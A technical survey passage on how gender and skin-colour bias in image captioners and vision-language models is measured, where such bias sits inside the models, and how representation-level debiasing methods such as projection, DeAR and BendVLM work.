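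Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, criticise LIC for this instability and for not measuring the direction of bias. If a captioner writes "a woman is holding a knife", LIC can't show whether the knife made "woman" more likely or the reverse. Their alternative, DBAC, also uses classifiers that read captions, but it hides gender words to test one direction and object words to test the other. Its scores for gender varied 70% to 84% less than LIC's when the researchers changed the classifier.

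To test whether bias scores move in the right direction, Nair and colleagues covered more and more of the people in the photographs given to BLIP, which then had to rely on objects to guess gender. The object-to-gender score rose from 10.0 to 33.4, as it should, while LIC fell from 11.3 to 0.1. LIC measures how far a caption gives away the person's gender once gendered words are removed, so it ought to fall when the captioner can no longer see the person, though Nair and colleagues count the fall against it.

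Whether a captioner appears to amplify bias can even depend on which of the two scores is used. All 13 captioners that Nair and colleagues tested had negative gender-to-object scores, meaning that they associated objects with gender less than human captions did. Two of them, OSCAR and SAT, had a positive LIC, which indicates amplification. Equalizer was closest to the human level, at −8.9 compared with −43.7 for NIC, so this score also suggests that Equalizer made gender influence the rest of the caption more. The evidence on how objects influence gender is mixed. Nair and colleagues found slightly less object-to-gender amplification in Equalizer than in NIC, but the table above shows more in Equalizer than in NIC+.

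### MaxSkew and gaps in caption quality

MaxSkew is a score for image search. Researchers give CLIP a neutral query, such as "a photo of a doctor", and compare each group's share of the top $k$ results with its share of all the pictures searched:

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k = \max_{a} \ln \frac{\text{share of group } a \text{ in the top } k}{\text{share of group } a \text{ in the pool}}$$

If men make up 70% of the top results and 50% of the pool, the value for men is ln 1.4, or 0.34. The value for women is ln 0.6, or −0.51. MaxSkew is the larger value, 0.34. It measures how far the most over-represented group exceeds its share of the pool, but does not show which group that is. The calculation uses no captions, so a low MaxSkew is weak evidence of how a captioner would describe people.

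A quality gap is simpler. Researchers score the captions for each group's pictures with a measure such as CIDEr, then subtract one average from the other. Ramos and colleagues instead turn the averages into shares $p_a$ and measure how far these are from equal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$d = \sum_a p_a \ln \frac{p_a}{1/|\mathcal{A}|}$$

With CIDEr scores of 100 and 90, the shares are 0.526 and 0.474, and $d$ is about 0.0014. The formula works for any number of groups, but $d$ no longer shows which group has the worse captions, and few readers would recognise 0.0014 as a ten-point gap.

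Captions of similar quality can also differ in their gender errors. Xiang and colleagues put example photographs and captions in the prompts of six VLMs. After eight examples showing only men, Phi-3.5-vision made 1.9 percentage points more gender errors on pictures of women than on pictures of men. After eight examples showing only women, it made 2.1 points more on pictures of men. Caption quality, measured with BLEU-4 as overlap with human captions, was nearly the same in the two conditions (35.8 and 36.4).

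Some quality scores may themselves be biased. CLIPScore uses CLIP to rate how well a caption fits a picture, without human captions for comparison. According to *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026), Qiu and colleagues found in 2023 that CLIPScore may reward gendered wording even where that wording is inappropriate. A captioner tuned for high CLIPScores could therefore learn to guess people's gender.

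A score from one task also does not carry over to another. In Xiang and colleagues' captioning test, MiniCPM-o's error rates for women and men were almost equal. When it had to continue phrases like "The doctor and" with "his" or "her", its error rate was 27.5 points higher for pictures of women than for pictures of men. The team also report that three of the six models changed the direction of their bias between two captioning datasets. That finding is much weaker, because the second dataset had only 119 pictures of each gender, and each of the three models had a gap of just one picture on it.

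### Labels on the person in the picture

All the scores in the studies above depend on labels for the people pictured, such as "woman with lighter skin". COCO's labels record how people looked to crowdworkers, so treating them as identity can hide misgendering. *Facing Identity* (2024) describes a 2019 study in which Scheuerman and colleagues used gender hashtags as labels instead. They ran 2,450 Instagram photographs posted with these hashtags through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft that assign people a gender. The services often gave different labels to the same photograph. *Fairness through Feedback* reports that they also did consistently worse on transgender people, a result that labels based on onlookers' impressions could have hidden.

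The labelling process can also remove difficult cases. Zhao and colleagues admitted only crowdworkers who correctly labelled test images on which five people had already agreed. This excludes careless workers but may also exclude people who see gender or skin colour differently. Workers disagreed most often about children, people with hidden faces, and people whose looks went against gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. The LIC study used only the 10,780 of 15,762 photographs that got a single gender label, so its tests leave out many of the people a captioner is most likely to get wrong.

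Lin and colleagues, whose test kept 3,410 photographs marked "unsure", combine the unwarranted gender words in those with the supported words lost from clear photographs in one score:

$$\text{CBR} = \sqrt{u^2 + (c - c_0)^2}$$

Here $u$ and $c$ are the percentages of captions of unsure and clear photographs, respectively, that contain a gender word, and $c_0$ is the value of $c$ before the remedy. A lower CBR is better. From the rates for LLaVA-1.5 given earlier, CBR is 36.2 with no remedy, 28.6 with the first instruction and 30.2 with the second. The second instruction left fewer unwarranted gender words than the first, but it scores worse because it removed more of the supported ones. The formula treats the original model's rate of gender words on clear photographs as the ideal, which someone who wants neutral captions would reject.

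### What else differs between pictures of women and men

Photographs labelled female differ from photographs labelled male in much more than the people they show. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, call these differences gender artifacts, meaning visual cues that correlate with the label. They trained classifiers to predict the label from COCO photographs after removing most of what the photographs showed. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a classifier ranks a random picture of a woman as more likely to be female than a random picture of a man. Guessing gives 50.

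| What the classifier received | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4 |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4 |
| The person as a white silhouette on black | 74.8 |
| The background, with a box covering the person | 70.8 |
| The person's pose, as 17 points | 64.8 |
| The same pose, centred and resized | 58.0 |
| The photograph's average colour, as three numbers | 58.0 |

Colour probably predicts gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. Some of these results may partly reflect guesses by COCO's caption writers, since Meister and colleagues took the COCO labels from captions. If writers tend to call a distant figure on a sports field a man, grass will predict the label even when the writers are wrong. But average colour and background also predicted gender in OpenImages, another photograph collection, where annotators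 had labelled the people directly.

Meister and colleagues conclude that a model's prediction of gender is close to incoherent, since the model may be predicting who is likely to be holding an umbrella. They also argue that trying to hide gender from a model is largely futile, and criticise methods like Equalizer for assuming that backgrounds contain no gender cues. But Equalizer's training goal doesn't need that assumption. The goal is to stop a captioner from using the background to choose "man", which makes sense because backgrounds do predict gender.

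Artifacts also weaken one conclusion of the LIC study. On a scale where 25 means that captions reveal nothing about gender, the human captions compared with OSCAR's averaged about 39, and OSCAR's own averaged 48.5. When Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia removed the person and the object most strongly associated with gender from the images, OSCAR's average fell only to 39.0. They attributed the remaining gap above 25 to bias from the language model. But the rest of the scene remained, and Meister and colleagues' results suggest that a scene alone reveals a good deal about gender.

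*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these spurious features, such as objects and backgrounds, affect bias scores. The researchers used photographs from COCO, PHASE and two other labelled collections, FACET and MIAP. Six VLMs answered questions such as "Is this person selfish?" with yes, no or unsure, and the bias score was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. The researchers then altered the photographs without changing how people perceived gender in them, and measured how much the score changed as a percentage of its original value.

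Lightly blurring the backgrounds in COCO changed LLaVA-OneVision's bias score by 166%. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed Qwen2-VL's score on FACET by 41%, and in one comparison Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased. Changing the brightness mostly changed scores by less than 10%. Brightness hardly differs between the women's and men's pictures in three of the four collections, so it works as a rough control, and the larger changes are unlikely to be noise.

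The percentages exaggerate the practical effect, however, because the team excluded only scores below 0.005. A gap that grew from one percentage point to two would count as a 100% change. The tests also used forced answers and CLIP searches rather than captions. Still, the results support the paper's advice to publish a bias score together with its sensitivity to such changes. But if a captioner describes women less favourably because photographers tend to picture them against certain backgrounds, readers still get worse descriptions of women. Knowing the cause helps mainly with choosing a remedy.

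*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* also proposes combining bias and sensitivity into one score, $\beta = \text{bias} \times (1 + \alpha\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the sensitivity and $\alpha$ sets its weight. According to the paper, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% is more trustworthy than one with a bias of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. With $\alpha = 1$, though, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the second still ranks as less biased. The ranking matches the paper's judgement only if $\alpha$ is above 2, and the scores don't determine what $\alpha$ should be.

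### The word list

Bias scores also depend on the list of words a program uses to decide whether a caption says "woman" or "man". The list for LIC includes "mother", "waitress", "cowboy" and "dude", but not "mom", "bride" or "businessman". If a captioner writes "a bride", the classifier can predict the gender from that word alone, and LIC counts an ordinary gendered noun as a sign of stereotyping. For skin colour, the LIC study used no list and left the captions unchanged.

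Word lists can also cause a correct caption to be scored as wrong. Xiang and colleagues count a caption as wrong if it has both male and female words, since each of their pictures shows one person. They would therefore count "A woman holding a picture of a boy" as an error.

Neutral wording causes a bigger problem. Xiang and colleagues' test counts neutral captions as correct, so a model that writes "person" for every man and "woman" for every woman has no errors, although it treats the two groups differently. Neutral captions also lower the overall error rate. If a model names gender in 20% of its captions and 1% of all its captions have the wrong gender, 5% of its gendered captions are wrong.

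As a remedy, the team tried replacing the example photographs in the prompt with computer-generated ones. The models then named gender less often, which would have lowered the error rates anyway, so the team compared only the captions that named a gender. In three of the four models, the difference between women and men was still smaller in most conditions, though usually by less than half a percentage point.

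A count of gender words, even a correct one, leaves out the rest of the caption. "A person in a dress with a handbag" counts as neutral, but most readers will picture a woman. LIC would take those details into account, which is a good reason to use it alongside an error rate.

### The categories allowed

A score can't show differences between people who share a category. COCO's labels have no category for non-binary people, so no score based on those labels can show how a captioner describes them. The commercial services that Scheuerman and colleagues tested could output only two genders, so their answers for non-binary people had to be wrong. Merging six skin types into "lighter" and "darker" also hides any differences within each group.

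The categories also determine which pictures a study includes. Zhao and colleagues labelled a photograph "both" if it showed a man and a woman of roughly similar size, and studies that need one gender per picture leave these out. Those studies can't show whether a captioning model mentions the man first, or calls him the boss and her the assistant.

### The case for labels

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that some captioners could write "person" for everyone, which would remove all bias in the choice of gender words. But they point out that researchers would still need gender labels, ideally supplied by the people pictured, to check whether a person's gender affects the rest of the caption.

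Average scores can hide serious failures. The captioner that Equalizer started from got gender wrong far more often for women than for men, which could not have been found without labels. *Fairness through Feedback* recounts that in 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru found serious accuracy problems for dark-skinned women in commercial gender classifiers. They needed labels for both gender and skin tone to find this.

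Labelling people to test a system is also different from building a system that labels them. Meister and colleagues oppose automated gender recognition in practice but recommend measuring results separately for each group. A wrong label in such a test mostly makes an average less accurate, whereas a wrong word in a caption misdescribes someone. If annotators mislabelled a random 10% of two equally large groups, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8. But real mistakes fall mostly on people who look unusual for their gender, so the distortion could be larger for them.

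For some questions, a perceived label is the right one. A captioner works only from a person's appearance, so testing whether it treats people who look like women differently requires labels for how they look to others. Labels for how people identify are needed to test for misgendering.

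## Where associations about people sit inside the model

A caption shows which word a model produced, but not what that word depended on. To find out, researchers examine the model's activations, the vectors it computes between the picture and the caption. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, the picture goes through 24 layers of a vision encoder. The resulting patch vectors, called visual tokens, then go through 32 layers of the language model together with the words of the request. Each layer changes the vectors, so a link between aprons and women could arise, strengthen or weaken at many points.

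### Reading, replacing and removing activations

The simplest approach is to read the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the pictured person's gender, from the vectors at one layer. Another way to read a visual token is to project it into a space of word vectors and look up the nearest words. *LatentLens* (2026) does this with vectors for words in context, and could interpret more visual tokens than two older methods, one of which could interpret less than 20% of them in models built on the language model Qwen2.

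Reading the vectors with a probe shows what information they contain, but not whether the model uses it. A probe might detect the colour of the kitchen walls almost perfectly even if the colour has no effect on whether the caption says "woman". In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-vision could distinguish women from men in most photographs but usually left that information unused and wrote "person".

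Replacing activations is a better test of whether the model uses the information they carry. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, save the activations from one run and insert them at a chosen layer in the other. If the output shifts towards the first run's output, the activations at that layer can affect it. But the swap is artificial, so it can reveal an influence that matters little when the model runs normally.

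A more selective test is to remove a single direction. Suppose $d$ is a vector of length 1 that points from the average of some male words to the average of some female words. For each activation $h$, researchers compute

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, removing the part of $h$ along $d$ gives $(0, 4)$. If the model's answers then change, they depended on something along $d$. That may not be gender alone, since female words might also lie closer to words for indoor scenes. The edit could also just damage the vectors, so a good experiment repeats it with a random direction.

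### Male answers for hairdressers and babysitters

Marin-Llobet and colleagues combined several of these methods in their study of workers whose gender isn't visible. Three of the four VLMs nearly always described these workers in neutral terms. The team also asked each model to guess, in one word, whether the person was male or female. The table gives the percentage of "male" answers for ten of the 15 occupations, each with 60 pictures, and the percentage of American workers in each occupation who are women.

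| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Scientist | 49 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Cleaner | 86 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
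| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The occupation clearly affects the models' guesses, since they mostly called makeup artists female. But they called hairdressers male 88% to 97% of the time, and the two Qwen models guessed "female" more often for pilots than for florists. A model that had learned workforce statistics would not make these guesses. No model answered mostly "female" for any occupation held mostly by men.

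These guesses are a poor guide to the descriptions a reader would see. InternVL2.5 called 92% of the hairdressers male when it had to choose a gender, but used no gendered words for them when it described the pictures.

### A female association that fades

To find out whether the models' activations also leaned male, the team devised LALS, the Latent Association Leaning Score. It compares each visual token with a list of male words, such as "father", and female words, such as "wife":

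1. Project the visual token at a given layer into the space of word vectors, using the method from *LatentLens*.
2. Find the $k$ gendered words closest to it by cosine similarity. The team used $k = 20$.
3. Count each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and take the average.

As a formula, with $g_i$ for the value of each word and $\mathcal{N}_k$ for the set of nearest words, the score of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

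$$\text{LALS}(t, \ell) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k} g_i$$

If 14 of the 20 nearest words are male and 6 are female, the score is (6 − 14)/20 = −0.4. A negative score means more of the words are male, and a positive score means more are female. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of its tokens with the strongest scores in either direction, which would be about 29 of 576 tokens.

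Several checks suggest that LALS detects something real. In a kitchen scene, the score was close to zero with nobody present. Adding a man produced a cluster of male-leaning tokens where he stood, and adding a woman produced a female-leaning cluster. Shuffling the labels on the gendered words reduced the signal by 98%. A probe trained on pictures of people whose gender was visible also gave predictions for the ambiguous pictures that correlated with LALS at 0.52, so the two methods overlap but often disagree.

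The team then sorted the occupations by whether their LALS scores in the middle layers were male or female, and by which answer the four models gave most often overall. Both were female for nurses and makeup artists, and male for firefighters, construction workers and cleaners. Florists, hairdressers, babysitters and preschool teachers had female scores but got mostly "male" answers. No occupation had a male score and mostly "female" answers.

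In the mismatched group, the female score rose through the early layers, levelled off and then dropped sharply towards the final layer, sometimes turning male. For nurses and makeup artists, it declined late but stayed female. Male scores lasted to the end and often grew stronger. The pattern was similar in all four models, though LLaVA's female scores only shrank towards zero. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) reports that probes detect social biases in text-only models most easily in the middle layers, which fits the middle-layer peak here.

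Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as a filter that lets male associations through and suppresses female ones. This description relies on a crude sorting of occupations into matches and mismatches. Averaged over the four models, 53% of the answers for preschool teachers were "male", compared with 43% for nurses, and this ten-point difference puts preschool teachers among the mismatches and nurses among the matches.

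It is also unclear how the filter could affect the answer. The model predicts each word from the vector at the last position in the sequence, which picks up information from the visual tokens as it passes through the layers. The model doesn't use the visual tokens that come out of the final layer, so a drop in their score there can't have made the answer male, although a decline that began some layers earlier might have contributed.

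To see whether instruction tuning caused the fading, the team compared Qwen2-VL-7B with its base version, which has not had that training. The base version had the same leanings for each occupation, and its female scores also faded, but less. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing pattern, at least in this model.

When the model got only the name of an occupation, such as "florist", and no picture, the female scores grew stronger in the late layers instead of fading as they did with pictures. The team concludes that the associations originate in the vision encoder, but this result can't establish that. The fading happens in the language model's layers, and a word's vector may change with depth for different reasons than the vector for a patch of a photograph.

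Clothing colour had a large effect on the scores in otherwise identical pictures. Giving a construction worker a pink hat instead of a blue one roughly halved the male score, and a nurse in pink scrubs had more than twice the female score of a nurse in blue scrubs. The model evidently associates pink with women. This test measured only LALS, so it doesn't show whether a pink hat would change the model's answer or its description.

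The whole analysis relies on lists of male and female words, so it can't show how the models represent non-binary people. Nearly all the pictures were synthetic. The team also tested Qwen2-VL on real photographs, but only ten for each condition. For construction workers, the scores changed across the layers in nearly the same way as they did with the generated pictures (a correlation of 0.90). For nurses, the correlation was 0.64, which was not statistically significant, and the nurse photographs also included doctors.

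LALS also depends on the projection into word space. The team have not tested other projections, and methods of this kind are less reliable in early layers. This affects the curves more than the forced-choice answers, which don't use the projection.

### Removing and adding a gender direction

In an appendix, Marin-Llobet and colleagues test whether Qwen2-VL uses the associations that LALS detects. They took the direction from male words to female words and removed it from every visual token at layer 16, where the female scores peaked. LALS fell by roughly 60% to 90% for the female-leaning occupations, and the answers changed too:

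| Occupation | "Female" answers before (%) | "Female" answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65 | 30 |
| Preschool teacher | 60 | 40 |
| Librarian | 50 | 40 |
| Pilot | 45 | 30 |
| Firefighter | 0 | 0 |

Each occupation had only 20 pictures, so the change for librarians is only two answers. But all four occupations that changed got fewer "female" answers, with the total falling from 44 out of 80 to 28. This is reasonable evidence that the model uses information along this direction, though it would be stronger with a control that removed a random direction.

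Removing gender information made the answers more male instead of more balanced. A model that guesses "male" when it has little evidence may do so more often once an edit removes its evidence for "female".

The team also tried the reverse, adding a female direction to the visual tokens for three of the mismatched occupations. This time they derived the direction from pictures of women and men. As they increased the direction's strength in Qwen2-VL's middle layers, "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%. In LLaVA, "female" answers reached about 97% before increasing the strength further began to degrade the model's text. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

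Adding the direction in late layers had no effect, which fits the idea that the model has already drawn the information for its answer from the visual tokens by then. This is weak evidence because activations are several times larger in late layers, so the same added vector was proportionally smaller. Both experiments also used only the forced choice, so they show that an internal edit can change a one-word guess, but not that it would change "person" to "woman" in a description.

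### Which layers are most sensitive

Zhipeng Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, altered activations one layer at a time. They asked each model whether a photograph showed, for example, a female nurse, then asked again with the other gender. In the second run, they mixed in 40% of the layer's activations from the first and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They call the size of this shift the layer's sensitivity.

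Replacing activations generally had the largest effect in the deep language layers. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, on photographs from FACET, replacing them in the last language layer produced a shift 65% as large as the full effect of swapping the gender word, compared with 33% in the first language layer and about 35% in the vision layers. The differences were much smaller on COCO, where the corresponding figures were 28%, 24% and 24%.

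The experiment's design favours this result. The two runs differ in a word of the question, and the language model processes the words. Its later layers also have an advantage because the output comes directly from the last one. LLaVA's vision encoder never receives the question, so its activations should be identical in both runs and replacing them should change nothing. The effect reported for all its vision layers therefore probably comes from something else in the procedure. InstructBLIP, another VLM, had effects close to zero in its vision layers, as expected.

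Even within one model, which layers were more sensitive depended partly on the prompt. When the team asked InstructBLIP about skin and hair without mentioning an occupation, its vision layers became more sensitive than its language layers. The team say that their method finds where a replacement shifts the output, not how bias arises.

The paper also tests whether sensitive layers are good places to intervene. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduces some of the weights in one layer at a time by 30% and measures the change in a bias score, the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender. The paper treats larger changes as larger reductions in bias, though by its formula they would be increases.

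| Weakened layer | Sensitivity | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, first | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| Language, middle | 0.069 | 0.003 |
| Language, last | 0.076 | 0.182 |
| Vision, first | 0.039 | 0.183 |
| Vision, middle | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Vision, last | 0.040 | 0.161 |

The middle language layer was the second most sensitive, but weakening it barely changed the bias. Zhipeng Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.33 between sensitivity and the change in bias, while the six pairs of numbers in the table give about −0.18. With so few layers, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant, so sensitivity was no use here for choosing where to intervene. The test covered one model and one way of weakening layers, and other edits might give a different result.

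Weakening the vision layers caused large changes, but these may not be improvements. The team warn that a model that can no longer process images properly may answer "no" by default. It would then rarely confirm the wrong gender, which looks like less bias, but it would also rarely confirm the right one. The team did not test what else the weakened model could still do, so they can't tell whether it became less biased or just less capable.

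The result for the last vision layer adds to the doubt. The score changed by the same 0.161 whether the team weakened the layer by 10%, 30% or 50%, and they suspect that the edit never took effect there. If it didn't, something else must have changed the score, and that may also have inflated the results for the other vision layers.

### Is the bias in the vision or the language component?

Other researchers find more of the bias in how models process images than in how they process text. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, studied GLIP, a program that finds objects in a picture from a list of object names. They measured how much the false detection rate for each object differed between pictures of men and pictures of women, then added up these differences to get a bias score. Masking the people in COCO photographs lowered the score by 33%, while replacing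 gendered words in the text with "person" lowered it by 15%.

GLIP doesn't write descriptions, so this result can't be compared directly with findings about VLMs. As Weng and colleagues acknowledge, a list of object names also leaves little room for language to introduce a stereotype. Masking a person hides much more than gender, including their pose, clothes and anything they are holding, so the 33% figure probably overestimates how much the visible signs of gender contribute.

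*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) looked for bias in individual attention heads, the units in each layer that pass information between image patches. When CLIP classified people's occupations, it labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. The team chose four of the encoder's 384 heads and replaced their output with its average over all pictures. The association between gender and predicted occupation fell only from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale from 0 to 1, but doing the same to random heads from the same layers did not produce the same effect.

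Most of CLIP's gender bias evidently lies outside those four heads. The same method worked less well for age. Yasser and colleagues also found that disabling a head could shift errors towards another group instead of removing them. Their analysis covers only what each head adds to CLIP's summary vector, so it may not apply to the patch vectors that LLaVA-type captioners use.

The most direct evidence that architecture matters comes from *Freeze and Reveal*, in which Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure on two kinds of model. They trained either the vision side or the text side on examples that go against gender stereotypes and kept the other side fixed. They then compared how accurately the model matched women and men with the right gender. The table shows the difference in accuracy for pictures of two people, with 0 meaning equal accuracy.

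| Model | Text side trained | Vision side trained |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Training the vision side helped more in CLIP, while training the text side helped more in PaliGemma 2, a VLM that writes text. Kavuri and colleagues conclude that these are the more biased parts, but the experiment shows which part was more useful to train, which may not be where the bias began. PaliGemma 2 has 2.5 billion parameters on the text side and 0.5 billion on the vision side, so the text side may have had more capacity to learn. Training one component can also compensate for a fault in another.

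In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) examined changes between layers instead. They asked VLMs which gender would do better in a given occupation, and counted answers such as "equal" or "both" as fair. When they read an answer from each of the last ten layers, fairness peaked before the final layer and then dropped suddenly.

This resembles the late fading that Marin-Llobet and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. A model could associate a faceless florist with women and still answer that both genders make equally good florists. Lan and colleagues also told the models to treat the pictures as references rather than strong evidence, so their test mainly measures general opinions. Even so, showing LLaVA-NeXT only a picture of a man led it to give fewer fair answers, and more "male" ones, to a question about society as a whole.

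Some researchers mainly blame language. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, attribute gender bias to habits that the language model learned from text and try to reduce it by restricting attention inside the VLM. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, make a similar argument about objects. They removed from the visual tokens the directions along which ordinary captions vary most, and probes could then identify the objects in a picture more accurately. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture fell from 52.8% to 45.6%. Most of this research doesn't measure changes in written descriptions, as this result does, but the result doesn't show whether the words used for people would change.

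Conflicting results are common in this field. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to the difficulty of tracing how language bias spreads through a VLM. Differences between the experiments also explain much of the conflict over gender. Weng and colleagues got their largest effect by masking people in the picture, in a task with hardly any language. Zhipeng Zhao and colleagues changed only the question and found their largest effects in the layers that process it. Kavuri and colleagues used the same method throughout, and their results still varied between models.

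A stereotype may also depend on vision and language together. If a captioner writes "woman" because the image shows a kitchen, the vision encoder has to detect the kitchen, and the language model may supply the link between kitchens and women. Blocking either contribution would weaken the stereotype, so separate experiments could each attribute most of it to a different component. Weng and colleagues found this kind of overlap. Intervening on images and text together reduced bias more than intervening on either alone, but by less than the sum of the two separate reductions.

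## How representation-level debiasing works

Representation-level debiasing changes the vectors inside a model, or the component that produces them, so that the vectors carry less information about an attribute such as gender or race. Marin-Llobet and colleagues made a similar edit when they removed a gender direction from a model's vectors, but they did it to test whether the model's answers depended on that direction.

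Researchers designed most of these methods for CLIP and judge them mainly by MaxSkew, which measures how far search results over-represent a group. Several papers multiply the score by 100. On that scale, a MaxSkew of 20 means that the most over-represented group's share of the top results is about 1.22 times its share of all the pictures.

### Removing a direction

The simplest method is the projection that Marin-Llobet and colleagues used, $h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$. For debiasing, the direction $u$ points from one group to another. Researchers can find it by subtracting CLIP's vector for "a photo of a man" from its vector for "a photo of a woman" and rescaling the result to length 1.

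If $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, then $u \cdot h = 2$ and $h' = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. Since $u \cdot h' = 0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, $h'$ has no component along $u$. When the direction comes from texts, this requires no training or labelled pictures.

Other directions can still contain information about the group. Suppose that a set of kitchen photographs shows equal numbers of women and men, that 80% of the women and 20% of the men wear aprons, and that the model represents aprons at right angles to $u$. The projection doesn't change how the model represents aprons. A program that guesses "woman" whenever it finds an apron is right 80% of the time, and a captioner could still use aprons to choose "woman" after the projection.

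Researchers can instead calculate $u$ from labelled photographs, as the difference between the average vectors for women and men. The projection then makes the two averages identical, but it also removes some of the apron information, because the difference includes the apron. Groups with the same average can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two of the remaining coordinates are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for women and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for men, with both pairs equally common in each group. Neither coordinate predicts gender by itself, but their product is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. A VLM's language model is non-linear and can combine coordinates this way, so removing a direction doesn't stop it from using gender.

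A projection can also remove too much. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Orth-Proj, a method from 2023, in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*. Orth-Proj removes everything spanned by the vectors for texts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If the first coordinate stands for gender and the second for medicine, these vectors might be (1, 1) and (−1, 1). They span both coordinates, so Orth-Proj would remove medicine along with gender. Removing only the direction of their difference, (2, 0), would leave the medicine coordinate intact.

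Orth-Proj sometimes increases bias. *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on searches for negative words such as "terrorist". With the smaller of two CLIP models, gender MaxSkew fell from 74.9 to 28.4 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, but rose from 33.8 to 52.0 on FairFace, a set of cropped faces. With the larger model, it fell on FairFace from 30.0 to 15.5. Gerych and colleagues point out that a text's vector can be closer to pictures of one gender even when it has no component along the gender direction. For example, pictures of male and female nurses may differ in ways that the words "male" and "female" don't capture.

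### Learned corrections

Other methods learn an edit from labelled pictures using an adversary, a classifier trained to predict the pictured person's group. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) put a short series of learned vectors, the prompt array, in front of each text query. The adversary predicts the person's group from the picture's similarity to the queries, and training adjusts the array to make those predictions less accurate. An array that turned every query into noise would also prevent accurate predictions, so the team trained it at the same time to keep matching pictures and texts close together.

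In *DeAR*, Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023) instead edited CLIP's summary vector for the picture. They first trained a classifier to predict race, gender and age from 86,700 labelled FairFace photographs. Then they trained a single linear layer to produce a correction, which they added to the vector. The correction had to keep the vector close to the original while making the classifier's predictions both wrong and uncertain. The predictions had to be uncertain because anyone could recover gender from a classifier that is always wrong by reversing its answers.

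Fooling one classifier doesn't prove that the information is gone, because another classifier might still find it. The gains were also smaller for photographs of people in scenes than for cropped faces. In the top 1,000 results from FairFace, a set of cropped faces, gender MaxSkew fell from 29 to 17 for favourable captions and from 36 to 14 for unfavourable ones. Seth and colleagues also collected 4,934 web photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene. In the top 100 results from that set, the scores fell only from 13 to 10 and from 25 to 23. These photographs are closer than cropped faces to what a captioner usually describes.

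### Fitting the edit to each query

The gender direction for "nurse" may differ from the one for "handyman", so Gerych and colleagues calculate a new edit for every query:

1. A language model adds groups to the query, producing "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse".
2. BendVLM finds gender directions from these texts and removes them from the query's vector.
3. In a reference set of labelled pictures, it finds the 100 of women and the 100 of men that best match the edited query.
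4. It shifts the query's vector, as little as possible, until its average similarity to both sets is the same.

With two groups, step 4 amounts to another projection. If $m_F$ and $m_M$ are the average vectors of the two sets of pictures, BendVLM removes the part of the query's vector along $m_F - m_M$ and rescales the rest to length 1. Unlike Orth-Proj, it gets this direction from pictures relevant to the query.

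For the negative words, BendVLM reduced gender MaxSkew on FairFace from 33.8 to 8.0 and racial MaxSkew from 80.8 to 55.3 with the smaller CLIP model. It lowered MaxSkew in every test of these words, which no rival method did consistently. However, the reference pictures came from the same collections as the test pictures, which probably helped.

Reducing one bias sometimes increased another. After the team removed gender from searches for hair colours, both of their measures of racial skew rose, one from 0.606 to 0.837 and the other from 0.155 to 0.193. Step 2 seems to have caused this, because neither measure rose without it.

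Gerych and colleagues also tested written captions. They used ClipCap because, unlike LLaVA, it takes only CLIP's summary vector as input. They picked 20 pictures whose original captions were clearly negative or harmful and compared the captions before and after debiasing. They judged six of the debiased captions less harmful, three more harmful and 11 the same.

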